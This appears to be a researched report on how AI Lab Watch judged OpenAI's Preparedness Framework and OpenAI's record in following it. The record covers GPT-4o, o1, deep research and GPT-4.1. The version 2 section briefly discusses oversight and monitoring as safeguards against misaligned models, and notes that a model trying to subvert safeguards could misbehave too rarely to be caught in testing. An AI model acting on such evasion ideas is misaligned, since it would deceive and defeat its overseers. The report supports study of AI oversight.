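# AI Lab Watch's assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and of how OpenAI followed it

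## What OpenAI promised and how AI Lab Watch judged companies

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, labelled a beta, on 18 December 2023. It is a safety framework, a document that ties a company's safety measures to the dangerous capabilities its models show. OpenAI promised to test its models for catastrophic risks and to restrict those that scored too high. Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. The beta stayed in force until 15 April 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with a second version and described the changes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

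AI Lab Watch was a website and blog on which Zach Stein-Perlman judged how well AI companies were preparing for extreme risks. He criticized the promises in the beta framework and recorded where he thought OpenAI had failed to keep them. Neither judgment translates directly into the percentage he gave OpenAI on the website, because a company can fully keep a weak promise and can also earn credit for work it never promised to do.

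### The beta framework as a list of promises

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI chose to track four categories of such risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, a model's ability to act and acquire resources on its own. It defined four levels for each category: Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model at Low in CBRN is about as useful to a would-be attacker as a textbook or a search engine. The framework's restrictions depend on the three higher levels.

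| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled operators much faster at key tasks, for example more than twice as fast | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or executes a whole operation from a detailed plan | Develops working exploits of every severity across all software, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
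| CBRN | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or helps anyone with basic training in the field create one | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or completes the engineering or synthesis itself when connected to equipment |
| Persuasion | Matches typical human-written content, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Convinces almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
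| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small repository | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and replicates in the wild, escapes OpenAI's current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI called its estimates of these levels "speculative" and expected to refine them.

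OpenAI planned to give each model two scores per category by running the same tests on versions without mitigations ("pre-mitigation") and with them ("post-mitigation"). Mitigations are measures, such as refusal training and monitoring, that reduce the harm a model can do. OpenAI wanted the pre-mitigation score to reflect the worst case it knew how to produce, so testers would use base models with tailored prompts and versions trained further for the particular misuse being tested.

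With that scale in place, OpenAI made a series of promises that an outsider could, at least in principle, hold it to:

- OpenAI would test as often as needed to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including "whenever there is a >2x effective compute increase". Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power, so a doubling can come from a larger training run or from a better algorithm. Tests during training would use checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from one point in its training, and it may differ from the version released.
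- It would maintain a "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" with the level in each risk category before and after mitigations. This table is the risk scorecard.
- "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed."
- It would develop a model further only if the post-mitigation score was High or below. For a model at Critical before mitigations, it also wanted "dependable evidence" that the model would not start Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.
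- If a model reached High before mitigations in any category, or if OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would harden its security against theft of the model by the time the model got there.
- Qualified, independent third parties would audit the tests behind the risk scorecard and the corresponding mitigations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods.
- A Safety Advisory Group of people from across the company would review the evidence and recommend action. Management would decide, and the board could overrule it.

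Several of these promises have conditions attached. OpenAI defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so the deployment rule does not cover internal deployment, the use of a model within the company. Stein-Perlman came to see this as a serious gap. The Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership or the board would decide how often audits happened, and in its worked examples OpenAI added "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". OpenAI's own security team would assess whether security was tight enough. The document also has no stated safety buffer, a margin between the test score that triggers action and the level thought dangerous, so that a somewhat stronger later model is still covered. OpenAI did promise to act on forecasts as well as results, which could partly serve the same purpose.

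Under the framework, a Preparedness team would run the tests, keep the risk scorecard current and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. (OpenAI dissolved that team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).) The chair of the advisory group would forward each case with a recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who would decide. OpenAI specified that leadership could also decide without the group, which could not "filibuster". The board would receive the documentation without having to ask for it, and "may reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". The advisory group would also call for safety drills, recommended at least once a year, to practise for fast-moving emergencies.

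People outside OpenAI can check only some of these commitments. They can't see a monthly report or watch the board read it, and they can't tell when effective compute has doubled unless OpenAI discloses it. They can see whether the risk scorecard exists and whether it has an entry for every category. The scorecard also matters for the deployment rule, because without published risk levels the public has only the company's word that a released model scored Medium or below. The other likely place to look for those levels is a system card, the report a company publishes on a model's safety tests and their results.

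OpenAI made "Scorecard" one of the three sections of its Preparedness Framework, a public document, and described it as the place "in which we will indicate our current assessments". It did not explicitly say that the risk scorecard would be public, but Stein-Perlman read this as a promise to publish it, which seems the natural reading. In December 2023 the section held only a template, with invented levels and sample test results that had X% and Y% in place of numbers. That month, Stein-Perlman pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum post summarizing the document, that OpenAI described itself as adopting the framework even though all the tests were "illustrative" and the scorecard had not launched.

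### AI Lab Watch and its three outputs

Stein-Perlman launched the website four months later, on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described it as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people" and said it was just him, though he credited Michael Keenan with most of the web development. He had first hoped to attract wide attention to companies' safety practices, but by launch he had concluded that he was not on track to do so, and he released the site largely to get feedback on whether to continue. He continued for about sixteen months, then announced on the home page that he had stopped maintaining the site as of September 2025 and might return to it or hand it to someone else.

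The most visible part of the site was its company scorecard, in which Stein-Perlman rates how well companies behave. It is separate from OpenAI's risk scorecard, which was meant to rate how dangerous a model is. By July 2025 the home page of AI Lab Watch (2025) showed a percentage for each of seven companies, with OpenAI at 17%. Stein-Perlman listed actions that a company could take to improve safety, grouped them into categories such as risk assessment and misuse prevention, and looked for public information on what each company was doing. The overall percentage is a weighted average of the category scores. He set the weights by how important each category currently was for safety and how informative its criteria could be.

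The company scorecard therefore grades mainly practices. Under risk assessment, Stein-Perlman looked for tests of dangerous capabilities and for uplift experiments, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task. A company can earn credit for this work even if it never promised to do it or did it later than promised. At launch, some criteria also rewarded promises, including a commitment to assess risks before deployment. OpenAI's percentage score doesn't show how much of the beta framework the company carried out.

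AI Lab Watch listed what companies had promised on AI safety and extreme risks on a separate commitments page. Announcing the page on the AI Lab Watch blog, Stein-Perlman wrote that "it's not connected to the scorecard", and no entry on it changed a company's percentage. The page can show that a company made a promise, but not by itself whether the company kept it.

The announcement also explains why he thought companies should make promises. He wrote that a company that has found a good safety measure should announce it and, where relevant, show that it is carrying the measure out, partly because the announcement makes the company more likely to follow through and encourages others to do the same. He added that companies that disagree about the size of the risks can still commit to responses that depend on warning signs, as a safety framework does, and that they should distinguish plans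 from binding commitments. This distinction matters for the beta framework, where OpenAI wrote in one place that only models at Medium or below "can be deployed" and in another that it was "aiming to keep" risk at that level.

Most of his judgments on whether OpenAI followed the beta framework are in blog posts and short forum comments, written in response to particular events. In *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, from the summer of 2024, he compared two clauses of the beta framework with a notice on OpenAI's GPT-4o page and argued that the notice fell short of them. He added an update five days later, when OpenAI published more. His reasoning is easy to follow because he compares the promise directly with the conduct, but a verdict may hold only for the week in which he wrote it.

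Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI no single numerical grade for how well it kept to the beta framework, and he seems to have been wary of such overall judgments. He had planned to include an overall comparison in another page, which collected what he called integrity incidents at AI companies. He dropped the idea because, as he wrote in AI Lab Watch's *New page*, "I have little confidence in my high-level judgments on the topic". He also warned readers against counting incidents, because OpenAI and Anthropic talk more in public and commit to more, and so have more promises to break. He knew of no such incidents at xAI, apart from Elon Musk's personal affairs, because xAI never talked about safety.

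Promise-keeping can be graded numerically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies' public conduct against eight commitments they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI came first with 83%. That score is based on different promises and a different rubric, so it cannot replace the missing grade.

### What he could see from outside

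Stein-Perlman said on AI Lab Watch's home page, "I endorse the words more than the numbers", and he described the scores on particular criteria and the weights as "largely judgment calls". He also acknowledged that a scorecard designed to win broad attention would have used criteria that more people could agree on, focused less on existential risk, and had recognized experts do the scoring.

The other limit is that Stein-Perlman relied on public information, which made security hard to score. In a comment on the launch post, a reader, Dan H, said that Google seemed to protect its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but could not find objective criteria that would capture it from public sources.

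The same two people disagreed about OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give 20% of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Dan H called this a huge commitment. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, spread over four years. He thought this might be quite little by 2027, because the industry's use of computing power was growing exponentially. Dan H answered that OpenAI employees outside the team doing this research complained that it had too much. Both could be right, since Stein-Perlman was describing what OpenAI had promised and Dan H was describing what it was reportedly doing. Stein-Perlman tended to judge a promise by the least a company could do and still keep it, and he read the beta framework in much the same way.

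About a week before he published *Questions for labs* (2024) on 1 May, he sent questions directly to several companies, though he failed to reach Microsoft. One person replied, in a personal capacity, and answered none of them. In many of the questions, he simply asked about safety practices on which he had found no public information. He was sharper about broken or ambiguous commitments and about companies that took credit for measures nobody outside could verify. He asked OpenAI about the beta framework, its whistleblower policy, and whether METR, an independent group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, would get to examine future models before release.

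The silence is weak evidence, because he had allowed only a week for answers, had not pushed hard, and did not expect any. He later raised Anthropic's score from 45% to 48% after an Anthropic employee, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, sent him corrections. When he reported this, no other company had sent him anything substantive, so he was judging OpenAI by what it had chosen to publish. Where he found no sign that OpenAI had done something, it may still have done it without telling anyone.

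## What AI Lab Watch found wrong with the text of the framework

In a forum post of December 2023, Stein-Perlman called the publication of the beta framework "a good day for AI safety" and expected to be happy with the finished version. He liked that OpenAI had tied its safety measures to test results in advance, and he thought AI companies rarely promised their boards the power to overrule management. A day later he added a note to the post, "praise mostly retracted; oops", because the definitions of High and Critical had changed his mind. He now worried that a system "could very plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category". He still preferred the framework to nothing, and he hoped OpenAI would lower the thresholds in the final version.

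### The height of the thresholds

His example, which he said he had not cherry-picked, was the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) "of all severity levels, across all software projects, without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI set this threshold roughly where it expected catastrophe to happen, explaining that exploiting all software in this way "would lead to catastrophe from unilateral actors".

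Suppose a model could break into most but not all software on its own, and needed a person to outline any new kind of attack. Under the beta framework, that model would be only High, so OpenAI could keep training it. There is a similar gap between Medium and High. A model reaches Medium if, for example, it makes skilled attackers more than twice as fast. To reach High, it has to work without human help, either by developing exploits as valuable as a "zero-click" attack on an iPhone, which needs no action from the victim, or by running a whole operation from a detailed plan. A model that made attackers ten times as fast but still needed them would apparently stay at Medium, and OpenAI could release it.

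In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a long review of the beta on his blog, Zvi Mowshowitz also thought the Critical thresholds seemed too high, though he liked the document more than he had expected to.

The lack of a safety buffer made this worse. OpenAI planned to test at least every time effective compute doubled, but a model could cross a threshold between tests. Testers can also miss abilities that a better prompt would bring out. Anthropic had said it would design its tests to trigger slightly below the level that worried it, which Stein-Perlman considered one of the best things in its policy. OpenAI offered forecasts instead of a buffer. Stein-Perlman conceded that a buffer matters less than where a company sets its thresholds, since a low enough threshold has the same effect.

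### The dispute over autonomy

*The current state of RSPs* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) repeated the complaint without qualification: "The thresholds are very high." (RSP is short for responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's term, which Stein-Perlman used for every company's safety framework.) A reader, Ben Smith, replied that this looked wrong for model autonomy, which he thought was the right category for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. He argued that OpenAI's High level in that category would trigger much earlier than ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic promised stronger protections.

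| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High autonomy | Open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Harden security, and release the model only once mitigations bring the risk down to Medium |
| Anthropic, AI research threshold, in Smith's paraphrase | Fully automate an AI researcher, or double the speed of AI progress | Meet the ASL-3 security standard |
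| OpenAI, Critical autonomy | Survive and replicate in the wild, escape OpenAI's security, or do AI research fully autonomously | Develop the model further only once mitigations bring the risk down to High |

Smith seems right that OpenAI's High threshold is lower than Anthropic's. OpenAI's example of High was a single proposed code change that trains a new model to be better at editing code. A model that could replace a researcher could almost certainly do this, but a much less capable model might too. Anthropic's threshold looks closer to OpenAI's Critical, as Smith said. The rules that each threshold triggers also support his case. He assumed that Anthropic's threshold triggered its rules on deployment as well as security, but according to *The current state of RSPs* it triggered only the security standard, whereas OpenAI's High level also restricts release.

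Stein-Perlman conceded that the Critical level for autonomy "doesn't feel so high" and narrowed his claim. He now said that the Critical level was very high in cybersecurity, CBRN and persuasion, and that the High level was very high in cybersecurity. He added that he hadn't meant to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, which had not yet defined ASL-4, the level he thought mattered most. The narrower claim is easier to defend than the one in his post, but it doesn't settle the question of autonomy, because Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's High level was too high there as well.

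### Responses without content

An early trigger is of little use if the company hasn't decided how to respond to it. In November 2024 Stein-Perlman called OpenAI's promise of deployment mitigations "somewhat meaningless" because it was hardly more specific than a promise to deploy only when safe. He asked whether OpenAI planned to train models to refuse dangerous requests and, if so, how robust the refusals had to be and how OpenAI would tell whether they were robust enough.

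He found the rule for development even stranger. OpenAI wrote that a model "can be developed further" only if mitigations keep its risk at High or lower. Most of the mitigations it listed, such as refusals and restricting access to trusted users, limit what people can do with a finished model. It is hard to see how they would make a model safer during training, and Stein-Perlman wrote that the rule was "not meaningful, unless I misunderstand". He may have been a little harsh, since the list also included removing material from the training data and dividing up access inside the company, which could both apply during development. But OpenAI didn't say which measures would be enough. In its worked example of a model heading for Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI would stop training until mitigations were in place, and the only ones it described were against theft.

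The deployment rule covered only external release, but a company can do a great deal with a model it never releases, including using it to write the code for the next one. OpenAI defined development as activities "to enhance the technology", which doesn't cover ordinary use of a model by its own staff. On a literal reading, the company could therefore keep using a Critical model internally as long as it stopped improving it. The security rule would still apply, but it was meant to prevent theft of the model.

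The beta addressed the danger that a model might do harm of its own accord only in its sentence on the need for "dependable evidence" about Critical models. In December 2023 Stein-Perlman accepted that OpenAI was focusing on misuse for the time being and wrote that it would eventually need to say what evidence would suffice. By April 2025 he called the sentence "extremely frustrating". He thought that, taken literally, it set a standard that would be nearly sufficient for safety and probably very difficult to meet, but that OpenAI had given no method for meeting it and was clearly not taking it seriously.

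He objected that the framework did not bind Microsoft, even though OpenAI seemed to have a legal obligation to share its models with Microsoft. If Microsoft could deploy those models as it liked, even an excellent framework would not keep a dangerous one off the market. He hedged this point, which depends on the terms of a contract rather than on the framework's text.

### What version 2 repaired

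OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, gives four reasons for the rewrite. First, OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards, but that systems capable of posing such risks were close. Safeguards would also take more planning than measurement had. Second, OpenAI was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. Third, more companies were building frontier models, which made sharing its thinking more important. Fourth, it had learned from a year of work on safety frameworks, its own and other companies'.

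OpenAI cut the tracked categories to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and moved persuasion out of the framework. Stein-Perlman did not object to removing persuasion. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels and kept High and Critical. In his review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman judged the new version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

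Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had fixed its reasoning about misuse. Under the beta, OpenAI would check its mitigations by rerunning the dangerous-capability tests on the mitigated model. A model that refuses dangerous requests will usually fail such tests and so look safe, although users may be able to get past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat them. OpenAI had said it would also look for the worst known case after mitigations, so a determined tester could have tried jailbreaks. But by 2025 OpenAI itself called this method "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". Under version 2, it must argue that users can't get harmful help from the model, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Stein-Perlman accepted all three as valid routes to safety.

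The other fix concerned misalignment during internal deployment. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI now requires safeguards against the model itself before large-scale use inside the company. Stein-Perlman called this much better than the old sentence on alignment.

### What it left unfinished

Cybersecurity was the only category that clearly triggered those safeguards. Stein-Perlman tentatively wanted self-improvement to trigger them too. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, also found it odd that OpenAI says several categories carry a risk of misalignment but requires protection in only one.

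The standard of proof was also loose. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI advertised stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. Stein-Perlman thought the phrase was almost meaningless, because anyone would want a risk sufficiently minimized at any level of danger. OpenAI listed five kinds of claim that could show a misaligned model would do no severe harm, including that the model has good values, that it reliably follows instructions and that human and AI overseers would stop it. For each route to harm, one or more of these claims could be enough. As possible evidence of good values, OpenAI suggested tests by people trying to provoke bad behaviour and the record of earlier models. Stein-Perlman objected that a model trying to subvert its safeguards could misbehave rarely enough to do so after deployment but never in testing. He had more hope for oversight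 and for restricting what the model can access, though he expected OpenAI's assessments of both to have serious flaws.

Version 2 still had no safety buffer, and he thought it covered forecasting less than the beta did. He still worried about the cybersecurity thresholds, because the High threshold required a model to automate attacks and AI might "massively boost" human attackers before then. The Critical threshold still seemed extremely high to him, although OpenAI had lowered the written requirement from exploits across "all software projects" to exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

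OpenAI also had not worked out how it would handle a Critical model. Version 2 requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. This default is strict, but it postpones the difficult work of specifying those safeguards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

The gap became a practical problem in August 2026, almost a year after Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining his site. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current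 Preparedness Framework". By then it was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released it two days later with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. Whether the halt rule applied in August is arguable, since OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. Stein-Perlman's criticism holds up either way, because OpenAI was still working out its response when the model already existed.

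### The promise that disappeared

In the beta, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned (further trained) versions of its models, with good reason, because extra training can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not. Version 2 gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do "if the weights will be released" (weights are the numbers that make up a trained model). For other releases, OpenAI promises to test a version that rarely refuses requests, equipped with the best available tools.

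The list of changes at the back of version 2 does not mention that OpenAI had narrowed this promise. The relevant entry describes "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's capabilities. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the change and wrote that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", as Fortune (2025) reported, though he was happy overall to see an update. He acknowledged that people could disagree about whether such tests were necessary. In a post quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he added that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and not following it, but that OpenAI should be clearer about having backed off.

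One argument for the narrower rule is that most attackers don't have the model's weights and so can't fine-tune it. But someone who stole the weights could, and OpenAI uses the same tests to decide which models need strong protection against theft. Stein-Perlman thought the change made little practical difference because, he wrote, OpenAI had "ignored the 'fine-tuned' part" while the promise was still in force.

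## The lapses AI Lab Watch recorded

Stein-Perlman mentioned the neglected fine-tuning tests only in a footnote. He put far more effort into the risk scorecard, where anyone could compare OpenAI's promise with its website.

### GPT-4o and the late scorecard

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and announced that it had evaluated the model under the Preparedness Framework. It said that GPT-4o "does not score above Medium risk" in any of the framework's categories, that it had tested versions with and without mitigations, and that more than 70 outside experts had looked for problems. It did not publish a risk level for each category or any results from the preparedness tests.

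If the statement was true, OpenAI had followed its deployment rule, which allows the release of a Medium model. But the statement was not the promised scorecard, and nobody outside the company could tell whether GPT-4o was Low or Medium in cybersecurity, for example. Stein-Perlman suspected that OpenAI hadn't decided between the two in some categories, though he said his argument didn't depend on this.

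In late July, a section headed "Risk Scorecard" appeared near the bottom of the GPT-4o page. OpenAI had dated it 8 May, five days before the model's release, but Stein-Perlman compared archived copies of the page and found that the section was missing on 24 July and present on 26 July. OpenAI wrote that a model's overall level was its highest level in any category, and that GPT-4o was at Medium both before and after mitigations. This meant that at least one category was at Medium, but OpenAI didn't specify which. Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* that this was "not what they committed to publish."

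Stein-Perlman was most frustrated that OpenAI didn't admit the shortfall. He thought it would probably have been fine for the company to say that it was behind schedule and explain its plan. Instead it took public credit for carrying out the framework. But he didn't accuse OpenAI of bad faith, and he disagreed when another forum user, Simeon, read the launch statement as intentionally very deceptive.

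He also complained that OpenAI had published nothing about how it tested GPT-4o, but conceded that the framework was less explicit on this point. He inferred the requirement from the scorecard section, which was supposed to describe the tests and be updated frequently. He found a clearer duty in the voluntary commitments OpenAI made to the White House in July 2023. Companies promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases", including the safety tests they had run, as far as they could responsibly disclose them.

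OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August, five days after Stein-Perlman's post. It contained test results and the scorecard, with a level for each category. In an update to the post, he wrote "yay OpenAI" and said the card had most of what he wanted, though it was "kinda light on details" about the preparedness tests. The scorecard lacked the row for "unknown unknowns", risks that OpenAI had not yet identified, but that row had never made sense to him.

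OpenAI published the scorecard almost three months after the release. The beta framework set no publication date, so "delay" is a fairer word than "breach". Still, outsiders needed the risk levels most when OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, and the delay does not excuse the company for claiming, between the release and the scorecard's publication, that it had followed the framework.

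### A week of testing

In July 2024, while the scorecard was still missing, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its preparedness tests of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet its leaders' launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

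A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A representative of the Preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said the team had done dry runs and lined up human testers in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. It had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The representative thought a week had been enough, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking how it worked.

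The fallback would have helped if the testers had found a danger, but not if they had missed one by rushing.

OpenAI had not promised a minimum testing period, so the short week broke no explicit rule. Stein-Perlman was fairly relaxed about the haste itself. He argued that a company need not test the final model if it has tested a recent version and left a large enough safety buffer. But OpenAI had no such buffer, so its plan depended on testing the final model well.

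### o1 and the earlier checkpoint

After OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, Stein-Perlman explained more fully the two ways a company can avoid releasing a dangerous model. It can test the final model before release, which takes time just when the company wants to launch. Alternatively, it can test a similar, older version, which gives the testers more time, but then it has to rely on a safety buffer to cover whatever the model learns afterwards.

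For example, suppose a model is dangerous if it scores 60 or more on a test that runs from 0 to 100. If a checkpoint scores 55 and the rest of its training adds 8 points, the released model would score 63.

| What the company tests (invented numbers) | Test score | Score that triggers action | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final model | 63 | 60 | The company notices the danger |
| The checkpoint, with no buffer | 55 | 60 | The company releases a dangerous model |
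| The checkpoint, with a buffer of 3 | 55 | 57 | The company releases a dangerous model |
| The checkpoint, with a buffer of 10 | 55 | 50 | The company notices in time to retest or add protections |

To be sure of catching the problem, the company needs a buffer at least as large as the later gain, which is 8 points in this case. It can't know that gain in advance, so it has to estimate on the high side.

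OpenAI ran the preparedness tests for o1 on a checkpoint that it called "near-final" in the system card (OpenAI, 2024), and it described no buffer. Some of the results looked odd. For example, the checkpoint did worse than the earlier o1-preview on college-level and professional hacking puzzles, in which a model has to break into deliberately vulnerable systems. With 12 attempts at each puzzle, it solved 13% of both kinds, while o1-preview had solved 25% and 16%. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. It rated o1 Low in cybersecurity and model autonomy and Medium in CBRN and persuasion, the same levels as o1-preview.

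Readers wondered why OpenAI would release a model worse than its predecessor. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the preparedness tests "were run on an earlier checkpoint that does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 was better than the preview in every meaningful way. Mowshowitz wrote in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that this was hardly reassuring, because it meant OpenAI had checked a substantially weaker model for dangerous capabilities. He asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later he had no substantive reply.

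OpenAI added an explanation to the card on 19 December. The changes after the checkpoint, OpenAI wrote, had improved how well o1 followed formats and instructions. They were "incremental post-training improvements (the base model remained the same)", and OpenAI had determined that its earlier test results still applied. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model uses what it has already learned.)

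This defence is weaker than it appears, because OpenAI had itself blamed the checkpoint's low hacking scores on poor instruction-following, which it then improved, among other things. A small change in training can matter a lot if it removes the main obstacle to doing a task. A commenter had similarly argued to Stein-Perlman, in a discussion of the GPT-4o tests, that the last part of post-training might be significant even when the last part of the earlier training was not.

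However, o1 itself was probably far below the limit. OpenAI had also rated o1-preview Low in cybersecurity, with better scores, and it could have released o1 even with a Medium rating. Mowshowitz thought o1 might belong at Medium in more categories, but he would have been surprised if it had reached High. He was more worried that the same mistakes could one day let a High model pass as Medium.

Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's approach to testing "isn't going well." OpenAI had rushed the GPT-4o tests to avoid delaying the launch, an aim he considered reasonable. It had then tested a weaker checkpoint of o1, presumably to avoid another rush. He thought OpenAI would probably fail to notice a model that was dangerous but not very obviously so. He credited the company for honestly publishing results that didn't look good.

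He also admitted that the framework did not explicitly require OpenAI to test the final model. In his comments on GPT-4o, he had at first called this a commitment, then added a note that the text might be ambiguous. The deployment rule most naturally means that the score should be for the model people get. But OpenAI had also written about forecasting, so it could argue that results from a closely related model were enough. The o1 case therefore shows a weakness in the text more than a clear breach of it.

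In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), he advised OpenAI to adopt a buffer instead of trying to fit all its testing in before a launch. He wrote that delaying a release is costly and usually unnecessary.

### The audits

In his November 2024 overview of companies' safety frameworks, Stein-Perlman wrote that the promised third-party audits had apparently not happened yet. He inferred this from the lack of any public sign of an audit, so a private one is possible.

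Outside organizations did test o1. METR ran its own tasks on an early checkpoint, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers or users don't share. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested a version, though OpenAI left their results out of the card. None of this was the promised audit of OpenAI's own tests. METR also had limited information. OpenAI had not told it which tool formats the model was trained on, and about 70% of the failures METR saw were probably spurious, for instance because the model used its tools incorrectly.

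As Stein-Perlman acknowledged, OpenAI had not committed to a date for the audits, so it could say that they were still to come. It could no longer say so after it replaced the beta in April 2025. Under version 2, outside evaluation happens only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. Stein-Perlman called this "weaker but more honest than the old PF", and wrote of the original promise that "OpenAI ignored that commitment". If no private audit took place, he was right, and of the cases he recorded, this one comes closest to a plain broken promise.

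An audit might also have helped people inside the company. "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it," a former employee told Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely.

Stein-Perlman's claim that OpenAI also ignored its promise to test fine-tuned versions is harder to judge. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it said it had used "custom fine-tuning and prompts" to bring out the model's abilities, and in the o1 system card it listed "custom model training" among its methods, "where relevant". This suggests that OpenAI did at least some of the promised testing. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained versions for particular kinds of misuse, as it had promised, but Stein-Perlman didn't give evidence that it hadn't.

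His overall view of OpenAI's conduct quickly worsened. In the November 2024 post, written after OpenAI published the GPT-4o card but before it released o1, he said that the company had struggled to implement the framework and had reportedly rushed its tests, but that it "seems to be mostly on track now". Five months later he called OpenAI "very untrustworthy on AI safety" and wrote that it abandoned its promises whenever that was convenient. He advised readers to assume that the company would do whatever its leadership wanted, since he did not expect the Safety Advisory Group or the board to object successfully. He was judging OpenAI's whole history, and the lapses under the framework were only part of his evidence.

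### Deep research and GPT-4.1

Stein-Perlman does not appear to have written about the two disputed releases of early 2025. Other people raised the alarm.

At the start of February, OpenAI gave Pro subscribers access to deep research, a tool that searches the web in many steps and writes reports. It ran on an early version of o3, then OpenAI's most advanced reasoning model. A commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI releases deep research agent* asked why there was no system card or preparedness evaluation and linked to a post by Miles Brundage, who was OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for advanced AI until October 2024.

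OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, said that the company had run preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch, and had taken more time for further tests before releasing the tool more widely. OpenAI rated deep research Medium in all four categories. It had rated o1 Low in two of them, cybersecurity and model autonomy, so the card contained new information about risk. If OpenAI's account is accurate, it followed the rule on deployment but was about three weeks late in showing this. The delay was shorter than with GPT-4o, but OpenAI had by then been using the framework for more than a year.

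OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card. It told the news site TechCrunch that it would not publish a separate card because "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". The beta framework still applied for one more day, and OpenAI described the later launch of o3 and o4-mini as the first under version 2.

Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as a significant improvement on GPT-4o in coding and in following instructions. Lovely also wrote that at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, OpenAI had committed to publishing safety results when it launched frontier models. Both promises apply only to "frontier" models, and in practice OpenAI decided which of its models qualified. It used this gap in the text to release GPT-4.1 without a system card. Its position that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is defensible, because it had already released and tested stronger reasoning models,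 and a weaker model adds little catastrophic risk. But without a card, outsiders had to take its word for that.

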